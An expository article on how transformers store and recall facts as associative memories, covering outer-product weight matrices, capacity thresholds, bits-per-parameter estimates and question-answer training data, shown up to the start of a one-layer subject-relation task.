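# Factual recall as associative memory in transformers: theory, question-answer training data and the linear representation of facts

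## Storing a fact and answering a question about it

Factual recall is a language model's ability to answer a factual question from its parameters alone, without a search engine or a reference document in the prompt. A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its developers never load a table of facts into it, yet a trained model will complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", so training must have left that association in the network's weights. One family of theories treats the weight matrices as associative memories, maps that return a stored output vector for the input vector paired with it. Storing a fact and producing it in answer to a question are separate abilities, and judging such a theory requires knowing what a network needs for each.

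### The fact as a triple

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of a subject, a relation and an answer, which many papers call the "object", such as (France, capital, Paris). Wikidata, a public database of facts, uses much the same form. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) tested language models by turning triples into fill-in-the-blank sentences and checking how highly a model ranked the right word among all the words in a fixed list. *BEAR* (2024), a later framework for the same kind of test, distinguishes between one-to-one relations such as a country's capital, many-to-one relations such as its language, and many-to-many relations such as sharing a border.

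A function is a convenient way to represent facts in a theory. In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) write $a^*(s, r)$ for the single correct answer to subject $s$ and relation $r$, so $a^*(\text{France}, \text{capital}) = \text{Paris}$. Several subjects may share an answer, but each subject has only one answer per relation. This definition excludes the pair (France, city), which has Paris, Toulouse and many other answers.

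Facts in ordinary prose are messier than triples. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) take the facts in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* from Wikipedia articles. They define a fact more loosely, as a proposition about an ordered pair of entities, because the relation between the two may be compound. The triple is a simplification, but it makes counting possible. $S$ subjects and $R$ relations give at most $SR$ facts, so one can ask how many parameters a network needs to store them all.

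### One prompt through a transformer

Most large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. The phrase "The capital of France is" has five tokens if each word is one token. An unusual personal name typically splits into several.

Each token first selects its embedding, a vector of $d$ learned numbers. In the original transformer $d$ was 512, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook. The embedding of "France" is the same in every sentence, and a separate mechanism supplies the order of the tokens. From there on the network keeps one vector per token position and changes it only by addition. Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$; this is the hidden state. Every layer makes two updates, one from attention and one from a small feed-forward network,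 the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron):

$$m_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_i^{\ell-1}), \qquad h_i^{\ell} = m_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}(m_i^{\ell}).$$

Real models also rescale the vector before each update (layer normalization), which these formulas leave out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream does no computing itself, but later layers take their input from it.

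The next word depends on the hidden state at the last position, the one for "is". The embedding of "is" contains nothing about France, so the information has to travel, and attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads. For position $i$, each head computes a weight $a_{ij}$ for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and then adds up transformed copies of the hidden states at those positions:

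$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)^\top (W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_V h_j.$$

The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one. $d_h$ is the dimension of the vectors that the head compares. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it carries over. If the vector $W_Q h_i$ at "is" aligns with $W_K h_j$ at "France", the head copies a linear transformation of the "France" hidden state to the last position. The same head or another can do the same for "capital".

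Word order matters because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "The capital of France is", "France" comes after "capital", so the hidden state at "France" can already reflect the relation. In "France has as its capital", "France" comes first, so the model has to combine subject and relation at a later position.

The MLP then works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in its summary of the architecture. It can respond to the combination of France and capital only once attention has brought both into one hidden state. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it out neuron by neuron. In the present notation, with $x$ for the incoming vector:

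$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = \sum_{u} \sigma(w_{\text{in},u}^\top x)\; w_{\text{out},u}.$$

Each neuron $u$ compares the hidden state with its own input vector $w_{\text{in},u}$ and adds its output vector $w_{\text{out},u}$ in proportion to the result. The sum over neurons can be read as a memory lookup, with the input vectors as keys and the output vectors as values. In the simplest case, one neuron's input vector matches the mixture of France and capital, and its output vector points towards "Paris". But a network does not need a separate neuron for each fact, because even a single matrix can store many key-value pairs as a sum of outer products. Associative-memory theories start from this form of storage.

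After the last layer $L$ the network compares the final hidden state $h_n^{L}$ with an output embedding $u_y$ for every token $y$ in the vocabulary. The dot product $u_y^\top h_n^{L}$ is that token's score, or logit, and a softmax over all the scores gives the probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) compresses the whole step, normalization included, into one line:

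$$p(\text{next token}) = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L)),$$

where the rows of $W_U$ are the output embeddings.

The final hidden state is a sum, so each score is also a sum. If one ignores the rescaling, the score of "Paris" splits into one part from the embedding of "is", one from each attention head and one from each MLP. Researchers use this split when they try to locate a fact in a particular layer.

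Theoretical work normally takes the token with the highest score as the model's answer. In everyday use, a program more often draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the correct answer, "Paris", scores 4.1, "Lyon" scores 3.9 and every other token scores far lower. The model is right by the highest-score rule, but with sampling it would answer "Lyon" about 45% of the time. A proof of 100% accuracy under the highest-score rule can therefore apply to a network that often gives wrong answers when its output is sampled.

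### How the weights get their values

Before training, the weights are random. Pretraining adjusts them on a very large body of text through next-token prediction, in which the model learns to assign a high probability to the token that follows at each position. The cross-entropy loss at a position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. If that token is "Paris" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.01. Gradient descent changes all the weights, including the embeddings, in small steps that reduce the average loss. Fine-tuning continues the same procedure on a smaller, chosen set of texts, often questions or instructions paired with good responses.

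A language model answers a question the same way it continues a sentence, by predicting the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". A capable model puts a high probability on "Charles" and, once "Charles" is added to the prompt, on "Darwin". But the statement "Charles Darwin wrote *The Origin of Species*" and the question about its author are different strings of tokens, and the loss on the statement does not include the model's error on the question. If training on the statement improves the answer to the question, it does so because the two computations share weights and hidden states.

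### Reproduced, readable, recalled

"The model has learned where Lincoln was born" can mean at least three things, and papers on factual knowledge do not always say which.

Storing a fact can mean reproducing the training text. For example, a model prompted with "Abraham Lincoln was born in" continues with "Hodgenville". Calderon and colleagues say that a model "encodes" a fact in roughly this sense. They prompt the model with the original passage up to the point where the answer should come, either leaving the last sentence unfinished or replacing it with a question. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses to at least one of these prompts are correct. Here, a stored fact means one that passes a test of this kind.

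Saying that a model stores a fact can also mean that the fact is readable from its hidden states. Researchers usually test this with a linear probe. They freeze the model, collect the hidden state at a chosen layer and token position for many subjects, and train a linear classifier to predict the answer from that vector. Success shows that the information is present there in a simple form. It does not show that the model's later layers use the information, since the probe has its own weights, fitted to the correct answers. A claim based on probing should also specify the layer and token position, because a birthplace may be readable at one position in a sentence but not at another.

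In the third sense, which matters most to someone asking a question, recall means correctly answering a question about a stored fact when that question was not in the training data. Calderon and colleagues use "knows" for a related standard that is stricter in one respect, because the model must answer each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two of the questions ask for the answer in different wordings, and the other two reverse the fact and ask for the subject. This standard cannot rule out that the same questions appeared in training, because outsiders have no access to the training data of the leading commercial models.

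Filtering the data would not fully solve the problem either. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) point out in *Physics of Language Models* that deleting "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may still leave the question in the corpus in French, broken English or similar wording. They instead use invented people, so they control every sentence and question in training.

### Anya Briar Forger's employer

One of these invented people is Anya Briar Forger. Her biography has six sentences, which give, in order, her birth date (October 2, 1996), her birth city (Princeton), her university (MIT), her subject (Communications), her employer (Meta Platforms) and the city where she worked (Menlo Park). Her name appears only in the first sentence, and the other five begin with "She".

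When a training biography reads "She had a professional role at" and the next token belongs to "Meta Platforms", the model must make that token probable to get a low loss. It could do so by linking the employer to her name, but the preceding text also contains four other facts that together identify her nearly as well. Allen-Zhu and Li draw the attributes at random for 100,000 people, from 67,200 possible birth dates and at least 100 birth cities. Date and city alone allow at least 6.7 million combinations, so that pair is unique for almost everyone in the set. A model can therefore learn, in effect, that a person born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton who studied Communications at MIT works at Meta. They call this "flawed logic", but it can achieve the same loss as linking the employer to the name, because the biography always gives those details before the employer.

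A question about which company Anya Briar Forger worked for contains her name but none of the other details. A model that learned to predict her employer from the date and the city therefore fails to answer it, although it can recite the whole biography without an error. A linear probe could read "Meta Platforms" from the hidden state just before the employer appears in the biography, but not from the hidden state at the end of her name.

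Only her name and a few stock words come before her birth date, so the weights do have to connect the name to the date. Even then, a question puts the name among other words, and the connection may not carry over.

In principle, the model could find the employer by reciting the biography from the name until it reaches the fifth sentence, if the question triggers the recitation and the model has room to write intermediate text. It can't do this when it must answer immediately. Calderon and colleagues therefore measure knowledge both with and without intermediate text.

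Putting the sentences in a new order each time might help, because the employer would sometimes follow directly after the name, and the model could no longer rely on the birth date to predict it. Including questions about some of the people among the biographies from the start (mixed training) might have a similar effect, since a question gives the model only the name to work with. Both ideas are guesses that have to be tested by training models.

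There are three questions to answer. The first is how a network stores the association between (France, capital) and Paris, whether in its weight matrices or in its embeddings, and how many such associations fit into a network of a given size. The second is which training text makes a stored fact retrievable by a question that was absent from the training data. The third is why a linear map can so often read the answer from the subject's hidden state, even though the cross-entropy loss does not require the answer to be linearly encoded there.

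## A weight matrix as an associative memory, and how much it can hold

The smallest model of factual recall has one relation and one matrix. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates it with countries as inputs and their capitals as outputs. Let there be $N$ countries and a list of $M$ possible answers. Country $x$ has an input embedding $e_x$ and answer $y$ has an output embedding $u_y$. Both are vectors of $d$ numbers, and $f(x)$ is the right answer for $x$. A single $d \times d$ matrix can then hold all $N$ facts at once:

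$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top .$$

Each term is an outer product, a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the $i$-th number of $u_{f(x)}$ times the $j$-th number of $e_x$. When it multiplies a vector $v$, the result is $u_{f(x)}$ scaled by the dot product $e_x^\top v$. So the term responds strongly to its own key $e_x$ and weakly to vectors that point elsewhere. To look up $x$, one computes $We_x$, scores it against every output embedding and takes the highest score, as a transformer does after its last layer:

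$$\hat f(x) = \arg\max_y \; u_y^\top W e_x .$$

Writing out $We_x$ shows what can go wrong:

$$We_x = \underbrace{\|e_x\|^2\, u_{f(x)}}_{\text{signal}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{z \neq x} (e_z^\top e_x)\, u_{f(z)}}_{\text{interference}} .$$

The signal is the right output vector, with coefficient 1 if the keys have length 1. The interference comes from all the other stored pairs, each of which adds its own output vector in proportion to the overlap between its key and $e_x$. Orthogonal keys would remove the interference, but a $d$-dimensional space has at most $d$ orthogonal vectors, so some interference is unavoidable beyond $d$ facts. Recall still works as long as the right answer scores highest, because the highest-score rule doesn't require $We_x$ to equal $u_{f(x)}$.

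### Three and four keys in two dimensions

Three keys of length 1 can be placed in the plane at angles of 120 degrees to each other, with the same three vectors used as outputs. Any two of these vectors have a dot product of $-0.5$. The memory can store any one-to-one mapping from keys to outputs. When a key is looked up, its own pair contributes 1 to the score of the right answer. The other two pairs each add $(-0.5)(-0.5) = 0.25$, so interference raises the score to 1.5. Each wrong answer scores $-0.5 - 0.5 + 0.25 = -0.75$. The memory therefore holds three facts in two dimensions without an error, one more than orthogonal keys would allow.

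This depends on a lucky arrangement. Now take four keys at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, again with the same vectors as outputs. If every key maps to itself, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 0. But suppose the outputs for 90 and 180 degrees change places. The sum of outer products is then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and every lookup ends in a tie:

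| Key | Right output | Score of 0° | Score of 90° | Score of 180° | Score of 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0° | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 90° | 180° | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 180° | 90° | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 270° | 270° | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

No matrix can store this mapping. The key at 180 degrees is the negative of the key at 0 degrees, so any matrix maps the two to opposite vectors, and their highest-scoring outputs must also be opposite. The mapping requires outputs at 90 and 0 degrees, which are not opposite. Of the 24 one-to-one mappings on these four keys, a matrix can store only the 8 that send opposite keys to opposite outputs. There is therefore one limit on what the plain sum of outer products can hold and a separate limit on what the best possible matrix can hold.

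### From pattern completion to transformer weights

Teuvo Kohonen described the sum of outer products in 1972 as a correlation matrix memory, and several others published similar models that year. Many papers call this method Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb's proposal that connections grow stronger between neurons that are active together. John Hopfield's 1982 network uses the stored vectors as both keys and outputs. It starts from a damaged pattern and runs until it settles, ideally on the intact pattern.

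A Hopfield network has to restore all $d$ components of a pattern. A token memory's output only has to be closer to the right entry in a fixed list than to any other entry, since the final comparison with the list removes the remaining error. A token memory can therefore store many more items. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) cites a capacity of about $0.14d$ patterns for the standard Hopfield network, whereas the number of token associations can grow almost as fast as $d^2$.

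Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to transformer weight matrices in *Birth of a Transformer*. They observed that a transformer often reduces its hidden states to single numbers of the form $v_j^\top W u_i$, such as the logit of an output token or an attention score. If the vectors on each side are nearly orthogonal, the matrix $W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$ makes this number approximately $\alpha_{ij}$ for every pair. Random vectors in high dimensions are close enough to orthogonal, because two random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.03 for $d = 1000$.

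Nobody writes such a matrix into a language model by hand, so the view needs an argument that training produces one. Bietti and colleagues supply it by computing the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for a single matrix between fixed input and output embeddings. In the present notation it is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_x\big[(\hat p(k \mid x) - p(k \mid x))\; u_k\, e_x^\top\big],$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's probability for answer $k$ and $p$ is the true one. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of outer products of embeddings. Start from $W = 0$, where the model gives each of the $M$ answers a probability of $1/M$, and let all $N$ facts be equally frequent. One gradient step of size $\eta$ then leads to

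$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_x \big(u_{f(x)} - \bar u\big)\, e_x^\top ,$$

with $\bar u$ for the average output embedding. Apart from the overall scale and the usually small correction $\bar u$, this is the outer-product memory. For the three vectors at 120 degrees $\bar u$ is zero and the match is exact. As Nichani and colleagues point out, the correction also disappears if one replaces the cross-entropy by the simpler correlation loss $-\sum_x u_{f(x)}^\top W e_x$. Later steps go on adding outer products, but they give more weight to the answers on which the model still errs, so a fully trained matrix can differ a good deal from the plain sum.

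In a real transformer, the vector that reaches a weight matrix is a sum of many parts. Bietti and colleagues therefore also consider an input made of a token embedding plus a position embedding unrelated to the answer. One gradient step averages over all positions, so the resulting matrix's output depends on the token and barely depends on the position.

They tested the view on a two-layer transformer with frozen random embeddings and synthetic text. Character pairs in the text occurred as often as they do in Shakespeare, except for some pairs that changed from sequence to sequence. A linear feed-forward matrix quickly learned the general frequencies, and the attention matrices learned most of the key-value pairs that the theory predicts for them. However, with 65 characters and $d = 128$, the input embeddings of the characters could have been exactly orthogonal among themselves, as could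 the output embeddings. Only the 256 position embeddings outnumbered the dimensions. The experiment therefore supports the description of the weights as outer products but gives little evidence about how many facts fit when $N$ is much larger than $d$.

### Why capacity grows with the number of weights

Nichani and colleagues answer that question for embeddings drawn at random from the unit sphere. Their first theorem covers a linear memory and a one-to-one mapping $f$. If $d^2$ is larger than $N$ times a sufficiently large power of $\log N$, the sum of outer products retrieves all $N$ answers correctly with high probability. Since $W$ has $d^2$ entries, the number of facts it can store grows almost in proportion to the number of weights.

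The proof follows the lead of the right answer over one wrong answer $y$,

$$\gamma_{xy} = (u_{f(x)} - u_y)^\top W e_x .$$

This lead averages exactly 1 over the random embeddings, because the interference is as often positive as negative. Its variance is about $2/d + 2N/d^2$, where the term with $N$ comes from the accumulated interference. This term is small because a stored pair interferes only if it overlaps with the lookup on both the key side and the output side. Each overlap is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a pair contributes about $1/d$, and $N$ contributions with random signs add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$.

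Let $d = 1000$, so the matrix has a million entries. With 10,000 facts, the standard deviation of the lead is 0.15, and the right answer is nearly seven standard deviations ahead of any given competitor. If the lead followed a normal distribution, we would expect fewer than 0.001 errors in all 100 million comparisons. With 100,000 facts, the standard deviation is 0.45, and an average lookup would put about 1,300 wrong answers above the right one, so the memory fails somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 facts.

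With orthogonal embeddings, the same matrix would hold only 1,000 facts. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026), which analyses how such memories train, assumes orthogonal embeddings and so requires $d$ to be at least the number of stored items. This simplifies the mathematics but excludes the case of more than $d$ items, where a matrix uses its weights efficiently.

Without the one-to-one condition, the lookup can become much less reliable. If the answers are continents instead of capitals, thousands of keys share a handful of answers. All the keys that belong to one wrong continent then contribute along the same output direction, so the second factor of $1/\sqrt{d}$ no longer reduces their interference. With $d = 1000$ and 10,000 keys spread over ten answers, the lead still averages 1, but its standard deviation rises to about 1.4. A given wrong answer would then outscore the right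 one about a quarter of the time.

A better matrix cannot fix this completely. With only two possible answers, the choice between them depends on the sign of $(u_1 - u_2)^\top W e_x$, which is the dot product of $e_x$ with the vector $W^\top(u_1 - u_2)$. That vector has $d$ entries, however many the matrix has, so it can fit arbitrary yes-or-no labels only for a number of inputs proportional to $d$. Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity of a linear memory may fall to about $d$ without the condition. Many ordinary relations, such as a person's birth city or a country's language, are many-to-one, so a purely linear memory suits them less well than it suits capitals.

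### The exact limit for a linear memory

The theorem left open how many facts the best possible matrix can hold. Two groups settled this for random Gaussian embeddings in 2026, with as many answers as keys. Giorlandino and colleagues derived the limit with methods from statistical physics. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, first conjectured the same value and then proved it in a revised version. As $N$ and $d$ grow, the critical ratio is

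$$\frac{d^2}{N \log N} = 2,$$

with the natural logarithm. If the ratio stays above 2, some matrix retrieves every answer with a probability that approaches 1. If it stays below 2, almost surely no matrix does, however one chooses or trains it.

A rough calculation explains both the 2 and the logarithm. The right answer scores about 1, and each wrong answer has a random score with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}/d$. Under the winner-takes-all rule, the right answer has to beat the largest wrong score. The logarithm comes from this requirement, because the largest of $N$ independent normal variables lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. Setting $\sqrt{2 N\log N}/d$ equal to 1 gives $d^2 = 2N\log N$.

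The plain sum of outer products needs a higher ratio. Barnfield and colleagues prove that it succeeds when the ratio is above 8, and they state that this constant is the best possible. A typical lookup already works at a ratio slightly above 2, but all $N$ lookups have to work, and random fluctuations leave a small share of the keys with too small a lead. To correct this, their proof sets aside a small block of coordinates and builds the ordinary memory in the rest. It then finds these keys and adds an outer product for each of them in the reserved block, with a weight that matches the deficit.

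Barnfield and colleagues show that nothing works below 2 by generalizing the example of the four keys in the plane. In that example, the lead of the right answer over the 270-degree output for the key at 0 degrees and its lead over the 180-degree output for the key at 180 degrees add up to zero whatever $W$ is, so they cannot both be positive. For a random set of embeddings below the threshold, there is almost always a similar combination, with positive weights on a very large number of leads.

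Giorlandino and colleagues instead study a "decoupled" version of the problem, in which every key has its own independent list of competing outputs. The original is hard to solve mathematically because all keys share the same list, which ties the conditions for different keys together. The decoupled version is solvable, and in simulations its accuracy curves were indistinguishable from those of the original. The solution also shows that the plain sum gives the right answers high scores on average, but with a wide spread, so some fall too low. The best matrix raises each right score only just above the level that the strongest competitor is likely to reach.

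For $d = 1000$, the limiting formulas give about 46,500 facts for the best matrix and about 13,200 for the plain sum. These figures are rough because capacity approaches the limiting formulas slowly as $d$ grows. Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices of realistic size hold more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction of $-3N\log\log N$ to the required $d^2$, which would raise the estimate for the best matrix to about 67,000.

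Some matrices in transformers also have restricted rank. For example, the rank of the product $W_O W_V$ in an attention head cannot exceed the head dimension. Nichani and colleagues show that a matrix of rank $m$ can hold about $md$ facts, up to logarithms. Giorlandino and colleagues find that the ratio $N\log N/d^2$ is 0.50 at full rank, 0.46 at half rank and 0.31 at quarter rank, and these values are proved for the decoupled version. A quarter-rank matrix, stored as two thin factors, takes half as many numbers as a full-rank one and has about 62% of its capacity.

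All these results require the right answer to rank first. A layer in the middle of a network may not need to meet that standard, since later layers can narrow down a list of candidates. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also ask when the right answer ranks within the top fraction $r$ of the list for nearly all keys. The logarithm then disappears, and $N$ can grow in proportion to $d^2$. For $r = 0.1$, their formula gives $N \approx 0.25\,d^2$, or roughly 250,000 facts at $d = 1000$. But the top tenth of that list still has 25,000 entries, so later layers would have to do most of the narrowing.

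### Adding a nonlinearity

Facts in transformers may be stored in the MLPs rather than in a single matrix. Nichani and colleagues prove that an MLP of width $m$, with $2md$ weights, can hold about $md$ facts, again up to logarithmic factors. The theorem does not require a one-to-one mapping. In the standard transformer design, $m$ is $4d$.

Their construction turns the MLP into an outer-product memory with sharper keys. It draws the input vector $w_i$ of each neuron at random and leaves it alone. The output vector of neuron $i$ is

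$$v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, h_k(w_i^\top e_x),$$

where $h_k$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree $k$. Hermite polynomials have a convenient property for a random Gaussian vector $w$ and two vectors $e$ and $e'$ of length 1. The average of $h_k(w^\top e)\,h_j(w^\top e')$ is zero if $j$ differs from $k$, and with the usual normalization it is $(e^\top e')^k$ if they are equal. When the MLP sums over many neurons, it approximates this average, and only the degree-$k$ part of its nonlinearity survives:

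$$F(e_x) \;\propto\; \sum_{z} u_{f(z)}\, (e_z^\top e_x)^k .$$

For $k = 1$ this is the linear memory. A higher power keeps the signal at 1, because $1^k = 1$, but removes nearly all the interference. At $d = 1000$, for example, $k = 3$ shrinks a typical overlap of 0.03 to 0.00003. The remaining error comes mostly from sampling only $m$ neurons and has a variance of roughly $N/(md)$, compared with $N/d^2$ for the linear memory. The full proof uses a variant of this construction in which the network is linear in small changes to its weights.

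The logarithmic factors omitted from this theorem can be very large. The theorem assumes a polynomial nonlinearity and a dimension $d$ of at least $N^{\epsilon}$ for some fixed $\epsilon$, and the power of the logarithm grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) puts the gap between this construction and its own at a factor of $\log^{11} M$. For 100,000 answers, this factor is about $5 \times 10^{11}$, so the bound, taken literally, guarantees nothing for a network of practical size.

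Nichani and colleagues trained linear memories and ReLU MLPs on random, fixed embeddings and searched for the largest number of associations $N$ that each could recall with at least 99% accuracy. For both, the number of weights needed grew in proportion to $N\log N$. With only 32 possible answers, the number an MLP needed grew in proportion to $N$.

Later constructions have closed most of the theoretical gap. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) builds an MLP from a formula instead of training it by gradient descent, and reaches the optimal growth rate. In its comparison, the older construction needed at least about ten times as many parameters to store the same number of facts. The new construction still needed 6 to 10 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent. The constructions prove that associative storage is possible and scales well, but trained networks store more facts per parameter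 than any of them. These results don't show that a trained MLP works the same way as a constructed one.

### Counting bits

There is a limit that no design can evade. Suppose each of $N$ inputs has an answer drawn at random from $M$ possibilities. There are $M^N$ such fact tables, and a model that consists of $B$ bits can take only $2^B$ different forms. To reproduce every possible table it needs

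$$B \ge N \log_2 M$$

bits. A hundred thousand facts with 1,024 possible answers each take at least a million bits. Nichani and colleagues turn this into a bound on the cross-entropy loss. If fact $x$ comes up with probability $p(x)$, and the facts are in order of frequency, the expected loss is at least

$$\log M \cdot \sum_{x \,\ge\, \lceil B/\log M\rceil} p(x),$$

with $B$ and $\log M$ in the same unit. In words, a model with too few bits can at best store the most frequent facts and guess at the rest.

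This leads to scaling laws, formulas for how the error falls as a model or its training set grows. Suppose the frequency of the $x$-th most common fact is proportional to $x^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, a pattern resembling word frequencies in text. If a model keeps the $K$ most common facts, the remaining ones have a total probability proportional to $K^{1-\alpha}$. Halving the error therefore takes twice the capacity when $\alpha = 2$ and four times the capacity when $\alpha = 1.5$. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2024) derives laws for outer-product matrices that cover both the number of parameters and the number of training examples, and compares different ways of setting the weights, including gradient-based training.

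A similar estimate gives the error from limited training data. After $T$ examples, a model has probably not seen facts with a frequency far below $1/T$. These are the facts beyond rank $T^{1/\alpha}$, and their total probability is proportional to $T^{-(1 - 1/\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = 2$, halving this part of the error takes four times as many examples, even if the model remembers every fact after seeing it once. A larger memory does not reduce this part, because it comes from facts missing from the training text.

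At the sharp threshold, $N \log N = d^2/2$ and each fact carries $\log_2 N$ bits, so the best linear memory holds $1/(2\ln 2) \approx 0.72$ bits per weight. The plain sum of outer products holds a quarter of that, about 0.18. A Hopfield network stores $0.14d$ patterns of $d$ binary components each, or 0.14 bits per entry of its weight matrix. A token memory stores far more items than a Hopfield network mainly because each item contains far fewer bits.

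In Part 3.3 of their *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much knowledge real transformers store. They trained models on controlled sets of facts and estimated that the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, even when they reduced each parameter to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the content of English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. At 16 bits per fact, that would be 875 million facts.

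In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured capacity on uniformly random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized. As the datasets grew, memorization rose to a plateau that depended on model size. Their figure measures a model's whole capacity, while the lower figure counts only the facts learned from a text and leaves out the capacity used to learn the wording around them.

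*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits. It also cites a 2024 estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about 1,000 billion parameters to memorize all of Wikidata in 100 passes through the data. So what a model stores in practice depends on how often each fact appears during training, as well as on the model's size.

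As the theory predicts, measured storage grows linearly with the number of parameters. This is only weak evidence for associative memory. The counting argument rules out faster growth for any model with a fixed number of bits per parameter, so any efficient storage scheme would also grow linearly. The measured two bits per parameter is also nearly three times what the best linear memory can hold, so a single linear map between fixed random embeddings cannot be the whole explanation.

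Nichani and colleagues prove that their linear memory still works after rounding if each weight keeps a number of bits proportional to $\log d$. For $d = 1000$ and 10,000 facts, their calculation gives about 27 bits per weight. This bound is loose because it allows entries as large as 10,000, while typical entries are around 0.1. The theorem explains why moderate precision is enough, but not why 8 bits are enough.

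### Embeddings that the memory cannot change

Every capacity theorem so far assumes fixed, random embeddings that contain no information about the facts, and only the weights are adjusted to store them. Nichani and colleagues defend this assumption by treating the memory as one component of a larger network. Many components use the embedding of "France", so no single one can reshape it for its own task. Their lower bound likewise excludes the embeddings from the $B$ bits.

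Random embeddings are a strong assumption, though not all of it is needed. Real embeddings vary far more in some directions than in others. Giorlandino and colleagues note that for Gaussian embeddings this doesn't change the capacity of the best matrix as long as the vectors still vary in every direction, because a suitable $W$ can rescale the directions to compensate. The plain sum of outer products does not rescale them. The argument also requires the embeddings of different tokens to be independent of each other. If related countries have similar vectors, their keys overlap by much more than $1/\sqrt{d}$ and interfere more.

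The newer MLP constructions need more parameters when the embeddings are unfavourable. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, the number of parameters is proportional to $\rho^{-2}$, where $\rho$ measures how well the output embeddings spread out. *MLPs are Hebbians* reaches the optimal rate for arbitrary embeddings only up to penalty factors.

Interference also increases the amount of training data needed. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a few steps of gradient descent in a one-layer transformer that must find the informative token in a sequence and return its partner. A smaller $d$ lets the network store more facts per parameter, but the embeddings overlap more and learning takes more examples. The network can be close to optimal in both storage and data use when sequences are short,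 but with long sequences it must either store fewer facts per parameter or train on more examples.

The larger worry is that real models train their embeddings. At $d = 1000$ and 46,500 facts, the matrix $W$ has one million entries, while the input and output embeddings together have 93 million. If the embeddings could be trained without restriction, training could set $e_x = u_{f(x)}$ for every country and leave $W$ as the identity matrix. Every lookup would then succeed, even though $W$ contained no facts. This works for only one relation, because France also has a language, a currency and a president, and a single vector cannot equal all their embeddings. There are many ways to divide the facts between embeddings and weights, ranging from this extreme to fully random embeddings. Bits per parameter cannot distinguish them, because the measure divides by all of a model's parameters, wherever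 the facts are stored.

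## How a one-layer transformer answers a subject-relation query

An associative memory takes a single vector as its key, but a question about a fact contains a subject and a relation, at different places and among other words. A transformer has to find both before it can look up the answer. Nichani and colleagues designed an artificial task that requires both the search and the lookup. They proved that one transformer layer can solve it with a number of parameters roughly proportional to the number of facts.

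### A subject and a relation among noise

The task has $S$ subject tokens, $R$ relation tokens and a set of noise tokens, and each prompt has $T$ positions. A random subject $s$ and a random relation $r$ occupy two random positions among the first $T-1$, and random noise tokens fill the others. The last position always holds the end marker EOS. The model has to predict the answer, $a^*(s,r)$, as the next token. For example, a prompt for the capital of France might be "lamp, capital, seven, France, cloud, EOS", and the correct next token is "Paris".

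The noise is independent of the facts, so it offers no shortcut like the one in Anya Briar Forger's biography.

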